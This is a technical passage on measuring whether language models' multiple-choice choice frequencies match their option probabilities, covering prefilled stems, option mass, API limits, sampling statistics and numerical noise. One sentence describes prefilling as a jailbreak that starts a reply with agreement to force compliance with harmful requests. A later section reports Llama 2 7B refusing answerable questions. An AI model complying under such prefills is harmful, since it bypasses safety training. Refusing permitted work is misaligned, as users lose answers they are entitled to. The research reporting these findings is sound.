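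Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, had already tested stems on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They took the idea from an attack on safety training, in which an attacker starts the model's reply with words of agreement to make it comply with a harmful request. Their default stem was "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: ", and they tried it on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 question sets.

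The next table gives the share of MMLU questions on which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary was one of the options.

| Model | Without a stem | With a stem |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 85.9% | 97.0% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7% | 41.2% |

The stem almost eliminated the problem for Llama 3.1 8B, but Phi-4 still gave some other token the highest probability on most questions. A researcher therefore has to repeat the checks after adding a stem.

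Stems also changed which letter the models ranked highest. On MMLU, a stem raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B's most probable letter from 63.1% to 68.4%, while asking in the prompt for only an option raised it to just 63.7%. For Gemma 2 9B, that request raised accuracy from 33.9% to 70.2%, nearly as much as the stem, which raised it to 72.1%. Stems did not always help. On a set of questions about moral decisions, for example, Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%, although Cappelletti and colleagues describe the gains from stems as consistent across all models and question sets.

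They found better calibration to correctness too. On MMLU, a variant of ECE fell from 0.206 to 0.129 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Accuracy changes because the stem changes how the model ranks the letters. The probabilities after a stem therefore describe replies that begin with that stem. A researcher who compares them with choices from ordinary chat replies can't tell how much of the gap comes from the stem. Starting the sampled replies with the same stem removes it as a source of the gap.

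### Why low option mass is only a warning

Guo, Zhang and colleagues flag a reading when the median option mass is below 0.5, which means that on at least half of the items, most of the next-token probability falls outside the options. The check takes little compute and needs no answer key. A flagged reading can still contain useful information.

Cappelletti and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. Without a stem, the model's most probable token was an option letter on only 2.4% of questions, but the most probable of the letters was correct on 97.1% of questions. The letters' relative probabilities therefore usually identified the right answer, even when the model was about to write something other than a letter.

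Guo, Zhang and colleagues found a similar case in lm-polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty. They tested its version of P(True), a method that Kadavath and colleagues popularized. In this method, the model receives a question and its own answer, then judges whether that answer is true. The library's prompt offers the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", but its code reads the probability of the word "True".

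When a true-or-false question quoted an MMLU question, the three Qwen3 models usually answered with a letter instead of "True" or "False". The most probable token was an answer letter for 387, 496 and 500 of the 500 questions. Many of these letters were C or D, which the true-or-false question doesn't offer, so they must have been answers to the quoted MMLU question. The median option mass of "True" and "False" was at most $1.2 \times 10^{-10}$.

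The table shows how well three scores ranked correct answers above incorrect ones, measured by AUC averaged over the three Qwen3 models. TriviaQA is a set of general-knowledge questions without listed options.

| Score | MMLU | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True", as in the library | 0.503 | 0.473 |
| "True" renormalised against "False", same position | 0.660 | 0.860 |
| "A" renormalised against "B", after a stem | 0.632 | 0.868 |

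Renormalisation alone made the score useful, although the option mass was still close to zero. The reason is that the library's score is a product:

$$P(\text{True}) = \mu \times \frac{P(\text{True})}{P(\text{True}) + P(\text{False})}$$

Here $\mu$ is the combined probability of "True" and "False". It varied between questions, and on Qwen3-4B it tended to be smaller when the model's answer was correct. The product therefore ranked correct answers below incorrect ones more often than not, with an AUC of 0.423 on MMLU and 0.185 on TriviaQA. Renormalisation removes $\mu$ and leaves the comparison between "True" and "False", which was informative.

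In the forecasting task, the option mass was also close to zero, and the renormalised forecasts were no better than chance. Because the option mass was close to zero in both cases, distinguishing them required a comparison with the outcomes.

A high option mass does not guarantee good forecasts either. Deleting the line that asked for a letter raised the median option mass on the Qwen3 models above 0.9998, but the resulting forecasts still ranked readers less well than the forecasts taken after the stem. Their AUC was lower by 0.049 on average across four models.

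Low option mass is a more serious problem when comparing probabilities with the model's choices than when ranking answers by correctness. At a temperature of 1, the option mass is the share of replies that open with an option. If it is $10^{-10}$, almost no replies open with one, and the researcher has to count text answers to learn anything about the model's choices. The renormalised probabilities may match those counts, but the sampling procedure doesn't guarantee that they will.

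### Letters or full option texts

Instead of letters, a researcher can score the full text of each option. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it:

$$P(\text{whirlpool bath}) = P(\text{whirlpool}) \times P(\text{bath} \mid \text{whirlpool})$$

This lets the prompt leave out the list of options, making it more like the ordinary text that a base model learned to predict. However, one answer can have several wordings. Suppose the question asks what people should use to submerge themselves in water, and the options are "puddle" and "whirlpool bath". The model may also give some probability to "bath" and "bathtub", which mean much the same as the second option but don't count towards it. Holtzman and colleagues argued in 2021 that this split, which they called surface form competition, makes models appear less accurate than they are.

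Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when the split can affect the result. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the two most probable options, and let $\mu$ now be the total probability of all the option texts. Other wordings cannot change which option comes first if

$$1 - \mu < p_1 - p_2$$

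Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that 0.10 belonged to other words for a puddle, "puddle" would reach only 0.45 and stay in second place.

The condition preserves the ranking but not the probability. If the remaining 0.10 belongs to "bathtub", a person counting the model's replies will probably credit "whirlpool bath" with 65% of them, although the probability of the exact text is 0.55. The scoring method alone causes this 10-point gap between probability and choice. Adding up the probabilities of all the equivalent wordings would close the gap, but Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that researchers rarely know every wording.

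Listing the options in the prompt and scoring their letters avoids most of this. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models of the time, including several versions of GPT-3, on three question sets. With lettered options and one worked example in the prompt, the option mass was close to 100% for every model.

Higher option mass did not always bring higher accuracy. Two models without instruction tuning, GPT-3 Curie and OPT 30B, were most accurate when the prompt left out the options, which was also when their option mass was lowest. The strongest instruction-tuned models needed to see the options to do well. These models are now several years old. A model can also follow the answer format almost perfectly, and so have high option mass, without knowing the answer. On MMLU, showing the options without the question raised the average option mass from 0 to 67%. Adding the question raised it by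 only about 3 points, but raised accuracy by about 12.

Holtzman and colleagues proposed a correction for scoring the full text of each option, which divides the option's probability given the question by its probability without the question. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that this improved accuracy when the prompt did not list the options, but generally reduced it for the strongest models. The corrected scores are also unsuitable for comparison with how often the model chooses each option, because they can be greater than 1 and so are not probabilities.

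For instruction-tuned models, lettered options are usually the better starting point, although a model may prefer some letters regardless of the answers beside them.

### When a provider hides the probabilities

All of these checks require the probabilities of particular tokens at a particular position. Companies that offer models through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send prompts and receive replies, often withhold these probabilities. Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial providers now return a logit only for each token the model writes, and no longer let users alter logits. Chauvin writes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that APIs more commonly return no probabilities at all. The rules differ between providers and change over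 time, so researchers should check the current API documentation before designing a study.

Some APIs return only a short list of the most probable tokens. If an option is missing from the list, its probability is unknown but no higher than that of the last token listed, so recording it as zero would be a mistake. Every option may be missing. AlpacaEval 2.0, a tool that uses a model to compare two answers, reads only the five most probable tokens. When Guo, Zhang and colleagues ran its prompt on Mistral 7B and Falcon 7B, neither permitted verdict was among the five on any of 64 items.

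If an API returns only the probability of the token that the model wrote, repeated sampling can reveal the others one at a time. Each run shows the probability of whichever option it produces. An option with probability $p$ appears at least once in $R$ runs with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^R$$

Perth, with a probability of 0.032, has a 96% chance of being chosen at least once in 100 runs. The researcher needs to know whether the API reports probabilities before or after it applies the temperature.

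A few APIs have a setting called `logit_bias`, which adds a chosen number to the logit of a chosen token. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, use it to measure calibration without seeing any probabilities. Their method works for questions with two possible answers. Let $z_+$ and $z_-$ be the logits of the two labels and $S$ the renormalised probability of the first one. For any threshold $t$,

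$$S \ge t \quad\text{exactly when}\quad z_+ - z_- \ge \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The researcher subtracts $\ln\frac{t}{1-t}$ from the first label's logit and uses greedy decoding. The model then writes the first label only if that label's probability before the subtraction was at least $t$. For a threshold of 0.8, the researcher subtracts 1.386.

Repeating this with different thresholds on the same question narrows down the hidden probability. Each query halves the possible range, so seven queries locate it to within 0.01. Plaud and colleagues credit this approach to Carlini and colleagues (2024). Plaud and colleagues add a way to estimate the overall calibration error with only one query per question.

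They do this by dividing the questions into random groups and giving each group a different threshold. Suppose that one group shows how many questions have a probability above 0.6 and how often the first label is correct on them, and another group shows the same for 0.8. Subtracting the second result from the first gives an estimate for the questions between 0.6 and 0.8, although the researcher never learns which questions those are. For the bin between thresholds $t_{m-1}$ and $t_m$, the estimated gap is

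$$\hat{\Delta}_m = \frac{1}{n_{m-1}}\sum_{i \in G_{m-1}} (Y_i - a_m)\,Q_i \;-\; \frac{1}{n_m}\sum_{i \in G_m} (Y_i - a_m)\,Q_i$$

Here $G_m$ is the group of $n_m$ questions that receives threshold $t_m$. For question $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the first label is correct, and $Q_i$ is 1 if the model wrote the first label; each is 0 otherwise. The midpoint of the bin, $a_m$, is used in place of the hidden probabilities. The estimated calibration error is the sum of the absolute values of the gaps.

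The method is less precise than reading the probabilities directly. With ten times as many questions, the theoretical limit on the squared error falls by a factor of about 2.5, compared with about 4.6 when the probabilities are visible. Plaud and colleagues tested the method on four open models that stood in for a commercial API. Recovering the hidden logits took four or five queries per question to reach a comparable error.

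The audit measures calibration against the correct answers. The same formula could measure calibration against the model's choices if $Y_i$ recorded whether the model picked the first label in a separate, unaltered run. Plaud and colleagues did not try this, and it would require a second query for each question.

The method also assumes that the model always answers with one of the two labels, so the probability it recovers is already renormalised and does not measure the option mass. A researcher can estimate the option mass separately by sampling replies at a temperature of 1, without any bias, and counting how many open with one of the labels.

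If an API offers none of these features, the researcher can use only choice frequencies. Even if it does offer them, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that a provider may quietly replace a model with a compressed or retrained version. If that happens between collecting the probabilities and collecting the choices, the two come from different models. Collecting both in the same session reduces the risk.

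## Counting answers and measuring the gap

A model's choice frequencies rarely match its option probabilities exactly, even if the software draws every answer directly from those probabilities. Chance, misread replies and hardware rounding errors all produce gaps, and the researcher has to know how large these gaps are before attributing any remaining difference to the model.

### Collecting and reading the replies

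Each run should start a new conversation with the same saved prompt, because earlier answers in the context would change the probabilities. The random seed has to change between runs, because with a fixed seed the software may draw the same answer every time, and 400 runs would then give no more information than one.

Setting the temperature and any truncation threshold explicitly is safer, since software fills in missing settings with its own defaults. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) compared the probabilities from a program that generates replies with those from a training program. It sampled at a temperature of 1 with no top-p threshold, which made the two sets of probabilities directly comparable.

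The researcher then assigns each reply to an option. For long replies, the simplest method is string matching, which means searching for a pattern such as "B." or "the answer is B". This takes little compute and is easy to check, but it can misclassify ordinary sentences. For example, "A sensible choice is Canberra" begins with a capital A but selects option B, and a refusal may mention every option.

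Wang and colleagues compared string matching with language models that read the replies. They labelled 2,070 replies to survey questions by hand, 414 from each of five instruction-tuned models, and kept a fifth of the replies for testing.

| Method | Replies classified correctly |
|---|---|
| String matching | 55% |
| Mistral 7B with instructions only | 35% |
| Mistral 7B with four examples in the prompt | 72% |
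| Mistral 7B trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral 7B trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

These results date from 2024, and a current model would probably need less training to identify which option a reply chooses. String matching also works much better on replies that follow a fixed format. Wang and colleagues did not label a sixth model's replies because they could easily match its answers to the options.

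An extraction method that misreads 4% of replies can shift a choice frequency by up to 4 percentage points, and more runs do not reduce this error. Hand-labelling a few hundred replies from the model under test gives an estimate of the error.

Replies that select no option need their own categories. Wang and colleagues combined two kinds of refusal, choosing a listed "Refused" option and declining to answer, but a comparison with option probabilities should separate them. A listed option has a letter and therefore an option probability, while a written refusal usually starts with a word whose probability isn't counted toward any option. Unreadable replies, such as those that break off early or name two options, form another category.

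Suppose that 400 replies include 240 for option A, 120 for other options, 30 refusals and 10 that nobody can classify. A's frequency is 0.60 among all replies and 0.667 among those that select an option. The first figure is comparable to A's probability before renormalisation, and the second to its probability afterwards. The unclassified replies leave some uncertainty, because A's frequency among all replies would be 0.625 if all ten meant A.

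*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* also measured the two separately. It had each model write 1,000 quiz questions and reported the share that software could parse. It then used only those questions to measure how evenly the correct answers were spread over the letters A to D.

### How many runs to collect

The standard error of a choice frequency is its typical chance error. For an option with probability $p$ and $R$ independent runs, it is

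$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}}$$

About 95% of the time, the frequency falls within 1.96 standard errors of the probability. For a margin $m$ on either side, the number of runs needed is therefore

$$R = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For Sydney, with a probability of 0.644, a margin of 5 percentage points takes about 350 runs. With 100 runs, the margin is 9.4 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, and a margin of 1 point takes about 8,800. The product $p(1-p)$ is largest at 0.5, so 385 runs are enough for a 5-point margin on any option.

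Rare options need more care. Perth has a probability of 0.032, so it should appear about 13 times in 400 runs, with a standard error of 3.5. If an option never appears in $R$ runs, the 95% upper limit on its true frequency is about $3/R$, or 0.0075 for 400 runs.

The researcher should also decide which option's frequency to measure before looking at the counts. If a model is equally likely to choose either of two options, the one it chooses more often in ten runs will have an average frequency of 0.62 rather than 0.5. Zhang and colleagues took the most frequent of their ten sampled answers as the model's final answer. This is a reasonable way to pick an answer, but the answer's frequency tends to overstate how often the model would choose it in further runs. Selecting the option by its recorded probability avoids this bias.

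### Three ways to measure the gap

Total variation distance, already used to compare decoding rules, applies equally to the choice frequencies $f_i$ and the option probabilities $p_i$:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |f_i - p_i|$$

The distance runs from 0 to 1, but it can be small even when the relative error on a rare option is large. If a model gives an option a probability of 0.1% but chooses it in 1% of runs, it chooses that option ten times as often as it should, yet the distance may be only 0.009.

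The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence responds to ratios:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(f\,\|\,p) = \sum_i f_i \ln\frac{f_i}{p_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and has no upper limit. With the frequencies first, as here, an option that the model never chose contributes nothing, but with the probabilities first, it makes the divergence infinite. Perth has about a 20% chance of never appearing in 50 runs, so this would happen in about one in five tests of that size even if the model matched perfectly. Adding a small number to every count prevents this, but the result then depends on the number added.

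The first order can also give an infinite value if the researcher records a probability of zero for an option missing from an API's short list and the model then chooses that option.

Pearson's chi-square test asks whether chance could explain the difference. Let $n_i$ be the number of times the model chose option $i$. The expected count is $Rp_i$, and the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_i \frac{(n_i - Rp_i)^2}{Rp_i}$$

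With four options, the test statistic has three degrees of freedom, because the fourth count follows from the other three and the total. If the probabilities are right, the statistic exceeds 7.8 only 5% of the time.

Chi-square measures the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the gap. If the answer frequencies stay the same, ten times as many runs give ten times the chi-square value, so with a very large sample the test will flag a difference too small to matter. The 7.8 threshold also becomes unreliable when an expected count is below about 5. With 100 runs, Perth's expected count is 3.2, so the researcher would have to merge Perth with another option or find the threshold by simulation.

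Testing many questions separately creates false alarms. Even if the probabilities are right on all of 1,000 questions, about 50 will exceed the 5% threshold. One remedy is to add up the statistics and their degrees of freedom across questions. For 100 four-option questions, if all the probabilities are right, the total should be about 300 and will exceed 341 only 5% of the time.

### The gap that chance produces

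Total variation distance cannot be negative, so chance errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. A model whose choices follow its probabilities perfectly will still show a positive gap in almost any finite sample. When no expected count is very small, the average gap is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{TV}] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi R}}\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

For the question about Australia, chance alone gives these average distances:

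| Runs | Average distance from chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.054 |
| 400 | 0.027 |
| 1,000 | 0.017 |

This baseline shrinks only with more runs per question, not with more questions. A study with 20 runs on each of 5,000 similar questions would measure an average distance of about 0.12 very precisely, but all of that distance could be noise.

The baseline also depends on how the model spreads its probability. With 400 runs, the baseline is about 0.035 for a model that gives four options 0.25 each, but 0.004 for one that gives two options 0.99 and 0.01. Comparing raw distances would therefore make the more confident model look better calibrated, even if both were perfectly calibrated.

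Simulation gives the baseline without relying on the approximation:

1. For each question, draw $R$ answers at random from the recorded probabilities.
2. Calculate the gap with the same code as for the real answers, including any bins.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
4. Compare the real gap with the average simulated gap and with the value that only 5% of the simulations exceed.

The same procedure works for an ECE based on choice frequencies, and for chi-square when some expected counts are small.

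### A worked audit

Suppose a researcher records the probabilities for the question about Australia, then collects 400 single-letter answers through an API without setting the temperature. The counts below are invented.

| Option | Option probability | Expected count | Observed count | Expected count at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A) Sydney | 0.644 | 258 | 304 | 305 |
| (B) Canberra | 0.237 | 95 | 74 | 73 |
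| (C) Melbourne | 0.087 | 35 | 17 | 18 |
| (D) Perth | 0.032 | 13 | 5 | 4 |

Sydney's frequency is 0.76, almost 12 percentage points above its probability. The total variation distance is about 0.12, more than four times the chance average of 0.027 for 400 runs. The KL divergence is 0.038 with the frequencies first and 0.045 with the probabilities first. Chi-square is about 27 on 3 degrees of freedom, and chance would produce a value this large about six times in a million.

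The pattern of the errors suggests a cause. The most probable option gained answers and the other three lost them, in proportion most heavily at the bottom. A low temperature does exactly this. If the software sampled at temperature $T$, the counts for two options should satisfy

$$\ln\frac{n_i}{n_j} \approx \frac{z_i - z_j}{T}$$

where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the logits. Sydney and Canberra have a logit difference of 1, and the logarithm of 304/74 is 1.41, which gives a temperature of 0.71. Comparing Sydney with Melbourne gives 0.69, and with Perth 0.73.

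Other explanations fit less well. A top-p threshold low enough to remove Perth would have left Perth with no answers. A simple preference for the letter A would have reduced the other options' counts in equal proportion, leaving Canberra 2.7 times as frequent as Melbourne, but the observed ratio is 4.4.

At a temperature of 0.7, the distance falls to 0.004 and chi-square to 0.2. The test now has two degrees of freedom because the researcher used the counts to estimate the temperature. Real counts would usually fit less closely than these. The unreported setting explains the gap, and rerunning the question with the temperature fixed at 1 would confirm this.

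Hidden settings have also distorted real tests. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five inference engines, the programs that run a trained model, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They kept the model weights, prompts and hardware the same and used greedy decoding. But one engine, Ollama, added an extra token to the start of the prompt and applied a repetition penalty of 1.1, which lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared.

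On GSM8K, a set of math problems, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek scored 61.9% with Ollama and 78.5% with the reference. Switching off the penalty by setting it to 1.0 raised the score by 11.7 points, and removing the extra token raised it by 7.4. These figures measure accuracy, but either default could also change how often a model chooses each option. Of the 2,257 surveyed papers that ran models locally and released no code, only 36% named the engine.

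### Opposite errors on different questions

A curve that pools many questions can look perfect when every question has a large gap. Consider two questions with two options each:

| | Probability of A | Frequency of A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| Question 2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 |
| Both pooled | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |

Both questions fall in the same bin, so the curve lies on the diagonal and the pooled ECE is zero, even though the average total variation distance per question is 0.20. The researcher should therefore also report the per-question distances, preferably with their median, the largest values and the share that exceed the simulated baseline for their question.

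*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its replies. It tracked a signed measure of how far training had moved the model's token probabilities. The measure stayed almost flat for about 700 steps while the rewards were already falling. Positive and negative values could cancel within a batch, but an unsigned measure stayed almost flat too, so cancellation cannot have been the only reason.

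### Numerical differences between runs and engines

The recorded probabilities are themselves slightly uncertain. Computers store each number with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. BF16, a common 16-bit format for running language models, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives a total that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding each small number to 1 separately gives 1, because the result is rounded down each time.

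Inference engines add up a great many numbers, and the order can depend on the graphics processors (GPUs) and on the batch size, which is the number of prompts the engine handles at once. Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) ran a similar test and recorded the largest difference in the five highest probabilities at each position.

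*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) instead looked at repeated runs of MMLU questions, running them 50 times in batches with other prompts, on four models and four kinds of processor. Pape and colleagues compared engines, and *Relax* (2026) compared a training program with an engine that generates replies. Both reported differences in the logarithm of the probability. At Sydney's probability of 0.644, a difference of 0.01 in the logarithm is a difference of about 0.006 in the probability.

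| Source | Number format | Difference found |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | BF16 | standard deviation of about 0.002 to 0.006 in the top token's probability |
| Yuan and colleagues | FP16 | standard deviation below 0.001 |
| *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* | BF16 | largest difference in probability averages 0.007 to 0.031, depending on the model and test |
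| Fu and colleagues | BF16 | range below 0.0001 for about 90% of token probabilities; about 1% reach 0.05 |
| Pape and colleagues | FP16 | mostly below 0.01 in the logarithm |
| *Relax* | BF16 | 0.0122 in the logarithm |
| *Relax* | FP16 | 0.0016 in the logarithm |

FP16 also uses 16 bits but keeps more digits than BF16, which explains its smaller errors. Yuan and colleagues found almost no variation in FP32, a 32-bit format that needs about twice the memory.

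Most of these differences are far smaller than the 0.116 gap for Sydney in the audit. The low figure for 90% of tokens in Fu and colleagues' study is less reassuring than it looks, though. They recorded the ten most probable tokens at each position, and most of those had probabilities close to zero, which barely move. Rounding shifted the logits by similar amounts at every level of probability, but a small shift $\Delta z$ in one logit changes the probability by about

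$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\Delta z$$

A shift of 0.1 would move Sydney's probability by 0.023 and Perth's by 0.003. Rounding therefore has the largest effect on options with middling probabilities, which are the most useful ones for this comparison.

Rare errors can be much larger. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* found a small average difference between a training program and vLLM, a widely used inference engine, but the largest differences in log probability were close to 1. A difference of 1 changes the probability by a factor of about 2.7, enough to turn 0.644 into 0.237. If a single question has an unusually large gap, it is worth reading the probabilities again before interpreting it.

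Some engines now offer modes meant to remove these differences. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether all the logits stayed bit-for-bit identical. With Llama 3.1 8B in vLLM's default mode, the logits stayed identical in 177 of 296 comparisons when the other prompts in the batch changed. With the engine's batch-invariant mode, they stayed identical in all 296. But on Gemma 3 4B, the same mode with the same attention software gave identical logits in only 193. These tests count every mismatch equally, so they do not measure how far the probabilities moved.

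Another of their tests, which matters for answers that come after other text, compared the logits an engine computes while generating a reply token by token with those it computes by processing the finished text in one pass. Researchers often count choices from the first process and take probabilities from the second. In vLLM's default mode, the two gave identical logits in 53 of 384 comparisons on Llama 3.1 8B and in 5 of 384 on Gemma 3 4B.

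The simplest precaution is to record the option probabilities during the same runs that produce the answers. If the probability of A varies slightly between runs, the expected fraction of A answers is the average of the recorded probabilities, so the researcher can compare the observed fraction with that average. If the probabilities must come from a separate pass, repeating that pass about 20 times at different batch sizes shows how much of the gap rounding could explain.

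## Chat replies and reasoning that come before the answer

Instruction-tuned models often write something before they name an option, from one word, such as "Sure", to several pages of reasoning. The model computes new probabilities after every token, so the option probabilities where the answer appears can be very different from those at the start of the reply. Neither set is enough to predict how often the model chooses an option, because the first applies only to one particular reply and the second only to replies that open with a letter. The prediction requires combining all the replies the model could write.

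### Adding up the routes to an answer

Let $s$ be the complete text that a model writes before its answer to question $Q$, and let $a$ be the option it then chooses. The chance of writing $s$ and then choosing $a$ is the probability of $s$ multiplied by the probability of $a$ after $s$. Different texts can lead to the same option, so the total chance of choosing it is a sum over all of them:

$$P(a \mid Q) = \sum_s P(s \mid Q)\,P(a \mid Q, s)$$

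These texts include the empty text, which covers replies that open with the answer. The probabilities sum to one if a refusal counts as a possible value of $a$.

*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives the same formula for models that reason before they answer. It adds that the result differs from the probability the same model assigns to an answer when it writes no reasoning.

The whole sum is infeasible to compute, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{50}$ different ten-token texts, but sampling can estimate it. At a temperature of 1, the software samples texts according to their probabilities, so the choice frequency approaches the sum as the number of runs grows.

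Another method is to sample $K$ texts, stop each one just before the answer, and average the option's probability at those points:

$$\hat{P}(a \mid Q) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a \mid Q, s_k)$$

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) takes this kind of average over independently sampled pieces of reasoning, then normalises the results across the candidate answers.

### A reply that opens with "Sure"

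Suppose a chat model answers a two-option question. Its reply begins with "A" 3% of the time, "B" 1% of the time and "Sure" 96% of the time. After "Sure", it chooses A in 20% of replies, chooses B in 70% and refuses in 10%.

| Opening token | Probability | Share choosing A | Share choosing B | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.03 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
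| All replies | 1 | 0.222 | 0.682 | 0.096 |

The bottom row comes from the formula, which for A gives $0.03 \times 1 + 0.96 \times 0.20 = 0.222$. In 1,000 runs, the model would choose A about 222 times, choose B about 682 times, and refuse about 96 times.

The renormalised first-token probabilities are 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. Among the replies that select an option, the actual shares are nearly the reverse, 0.246 for A and 0.754 for B. The 0.75 is accurate for the 40 replies in 1,000 that open with a letter, because 30 of those open with A. The model computes the probabilities after "Sure" from a different text, and the softmax does not make them match the first-token probabilities. The option mass of 0.04 shows that most replies do not open with a letter, but it does not show that those replies favour B.

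Cappelletti and colleagues distinguish two ways the first token of a reply can fail to show the model's answer. In first-token misalignment, the reply opens with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A". In first-token misinterpretation, it opens with a letter that isn't the answer, as in "A possible answer could be C". Misinterpretation raises the option mass, so a high option mass doesn't rule it out, but reading some complete replies can reveal it.

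The first word of a reply may have very little bearing on the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, found that the first token of a model's solution to a maths problem was usually an opener such as "First", "Let" or "To". On the GSM8K problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B gave its most probable opener an average probability of 0.653 and its twentieth most probable 0.000013. When Kim and No started the replies with each of these openers and let the model continue, it solved 87.69% of the problems with the most probable opener and 85.41% with the twentieth, although the first was about 50,000 times as probable.

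Further training seems to strengthen these habits. The base version of Google's Gemma 4 31B spread its probability over more openers, and its accuracy fell when it had to use less probable ones. The instruction-tuned version put nearly all its probability on one opener, even though its accuracy varied little from one opener to another. A model can therefore give its first word a very high probability for reasons that have little to do with whether its solution will be correct. Kim and No measured accuracy on problems without listed options, so their results don't show whether an opener changes the option a model chooses.

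### First tokens compared with written answers

The best-known evidence of a mismatch comes from a 2024 study by Wang, Ma and colleagues, who tested six instruction-tuned models: the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, two versions of Mistral 7B Instruct, and Mixtral 8x7B Instruct. For each question, they compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option the model chose in its written reply. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the two differ.

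They used MMLU and 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a set of survey questions from Pew Research Center polls. They asked each question with its options in ten different orders and averaged the results.

They also varied the instructions, using four prompts. In the loosest, they asked the model to select one of the listed options. In a stricter one, they added that it should give only a single letter, and in another they told it to start its answer with a single letter. In the fourth, they showed the format with an invented question that had the options "Option 1", "Option 2" and "Option 3" and the answer "C".

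On OpinionQA, the mismatch rate for Llama 2 fell from 66.2% in the 7B model to 13.3% in the 70B model. Stricter instructions reduced the rate for every model except one version of Mistral 7B, but did not eliminate it. On MMLU, where the prompt asked for only a single letter, the differences between models were similar to those on OpinionQA.

| Model | Mismatch rate | Accuracy of written answers | Accuracy of first tokens |
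|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |

Comparing only accuracies makes the two methods look almost interchangeable, because it hides most of their disagreement. Mixtral's two accuracies differ by only 0.4 percentage points, yet its first token and written answer selected different options on 9% of questions. Both answers were presumably wrong on some of those questions. On others, only the first token was correct, and these were offset by questions where only the written answer was correct.

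### Refusals and the effect of an example

Refusals caused part of the mismatch on the survey questions. Wang, Ma and colleagues counted both selected "Refused" options and written refusals, and found that Llama 2 7B refused 51.4% of the time and the 70B version less than 10%. The newer Mistral 7B refused more often than the older version, which they attribute to stronger safety training. All the models except Llama 2 7B refused most often with the loosest instructions.

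Llama 2 7B refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios", although these questions have an answer key and don't ask for an opinion. Its written replies scored zero on that subject, while the first-token method still picked a letter for each question. The first-token score may help show what the model has learned, while the score of zero reflects that a user would have received no answers.

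A considerable mismatch remained even with refusals excluded. Some of it came from the prompt with an example, which in five of the six models caused more mismatches than the instruction to start with a letter. Llama 2 70B's most probable first letter was C about 85% of the time with the example, compared with 32.1% with the instruction. The written answers were spread more evenly over the options.

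Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected that the model was copying the "C" from the example, so they changed the example's answer to "A/B/C". Both the first tokens and the written answers then moved from C towards A and B. An example meant only to show the format can therefore change both the probabilities and the choices, by different amounts. This is a particular problem for opinion questions, where no example answer is correct.

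### What a mismatch rate leaves out

Wang, Ma and colleagues generated their main results with greedy decoding and compared the option the model gave the highest probability with the option it chose in its reply. They did not measure how often a model would choose each option in repeated runs, so a mismatch rate can be very different from the gap between an option's probability and how often the model chooses it.

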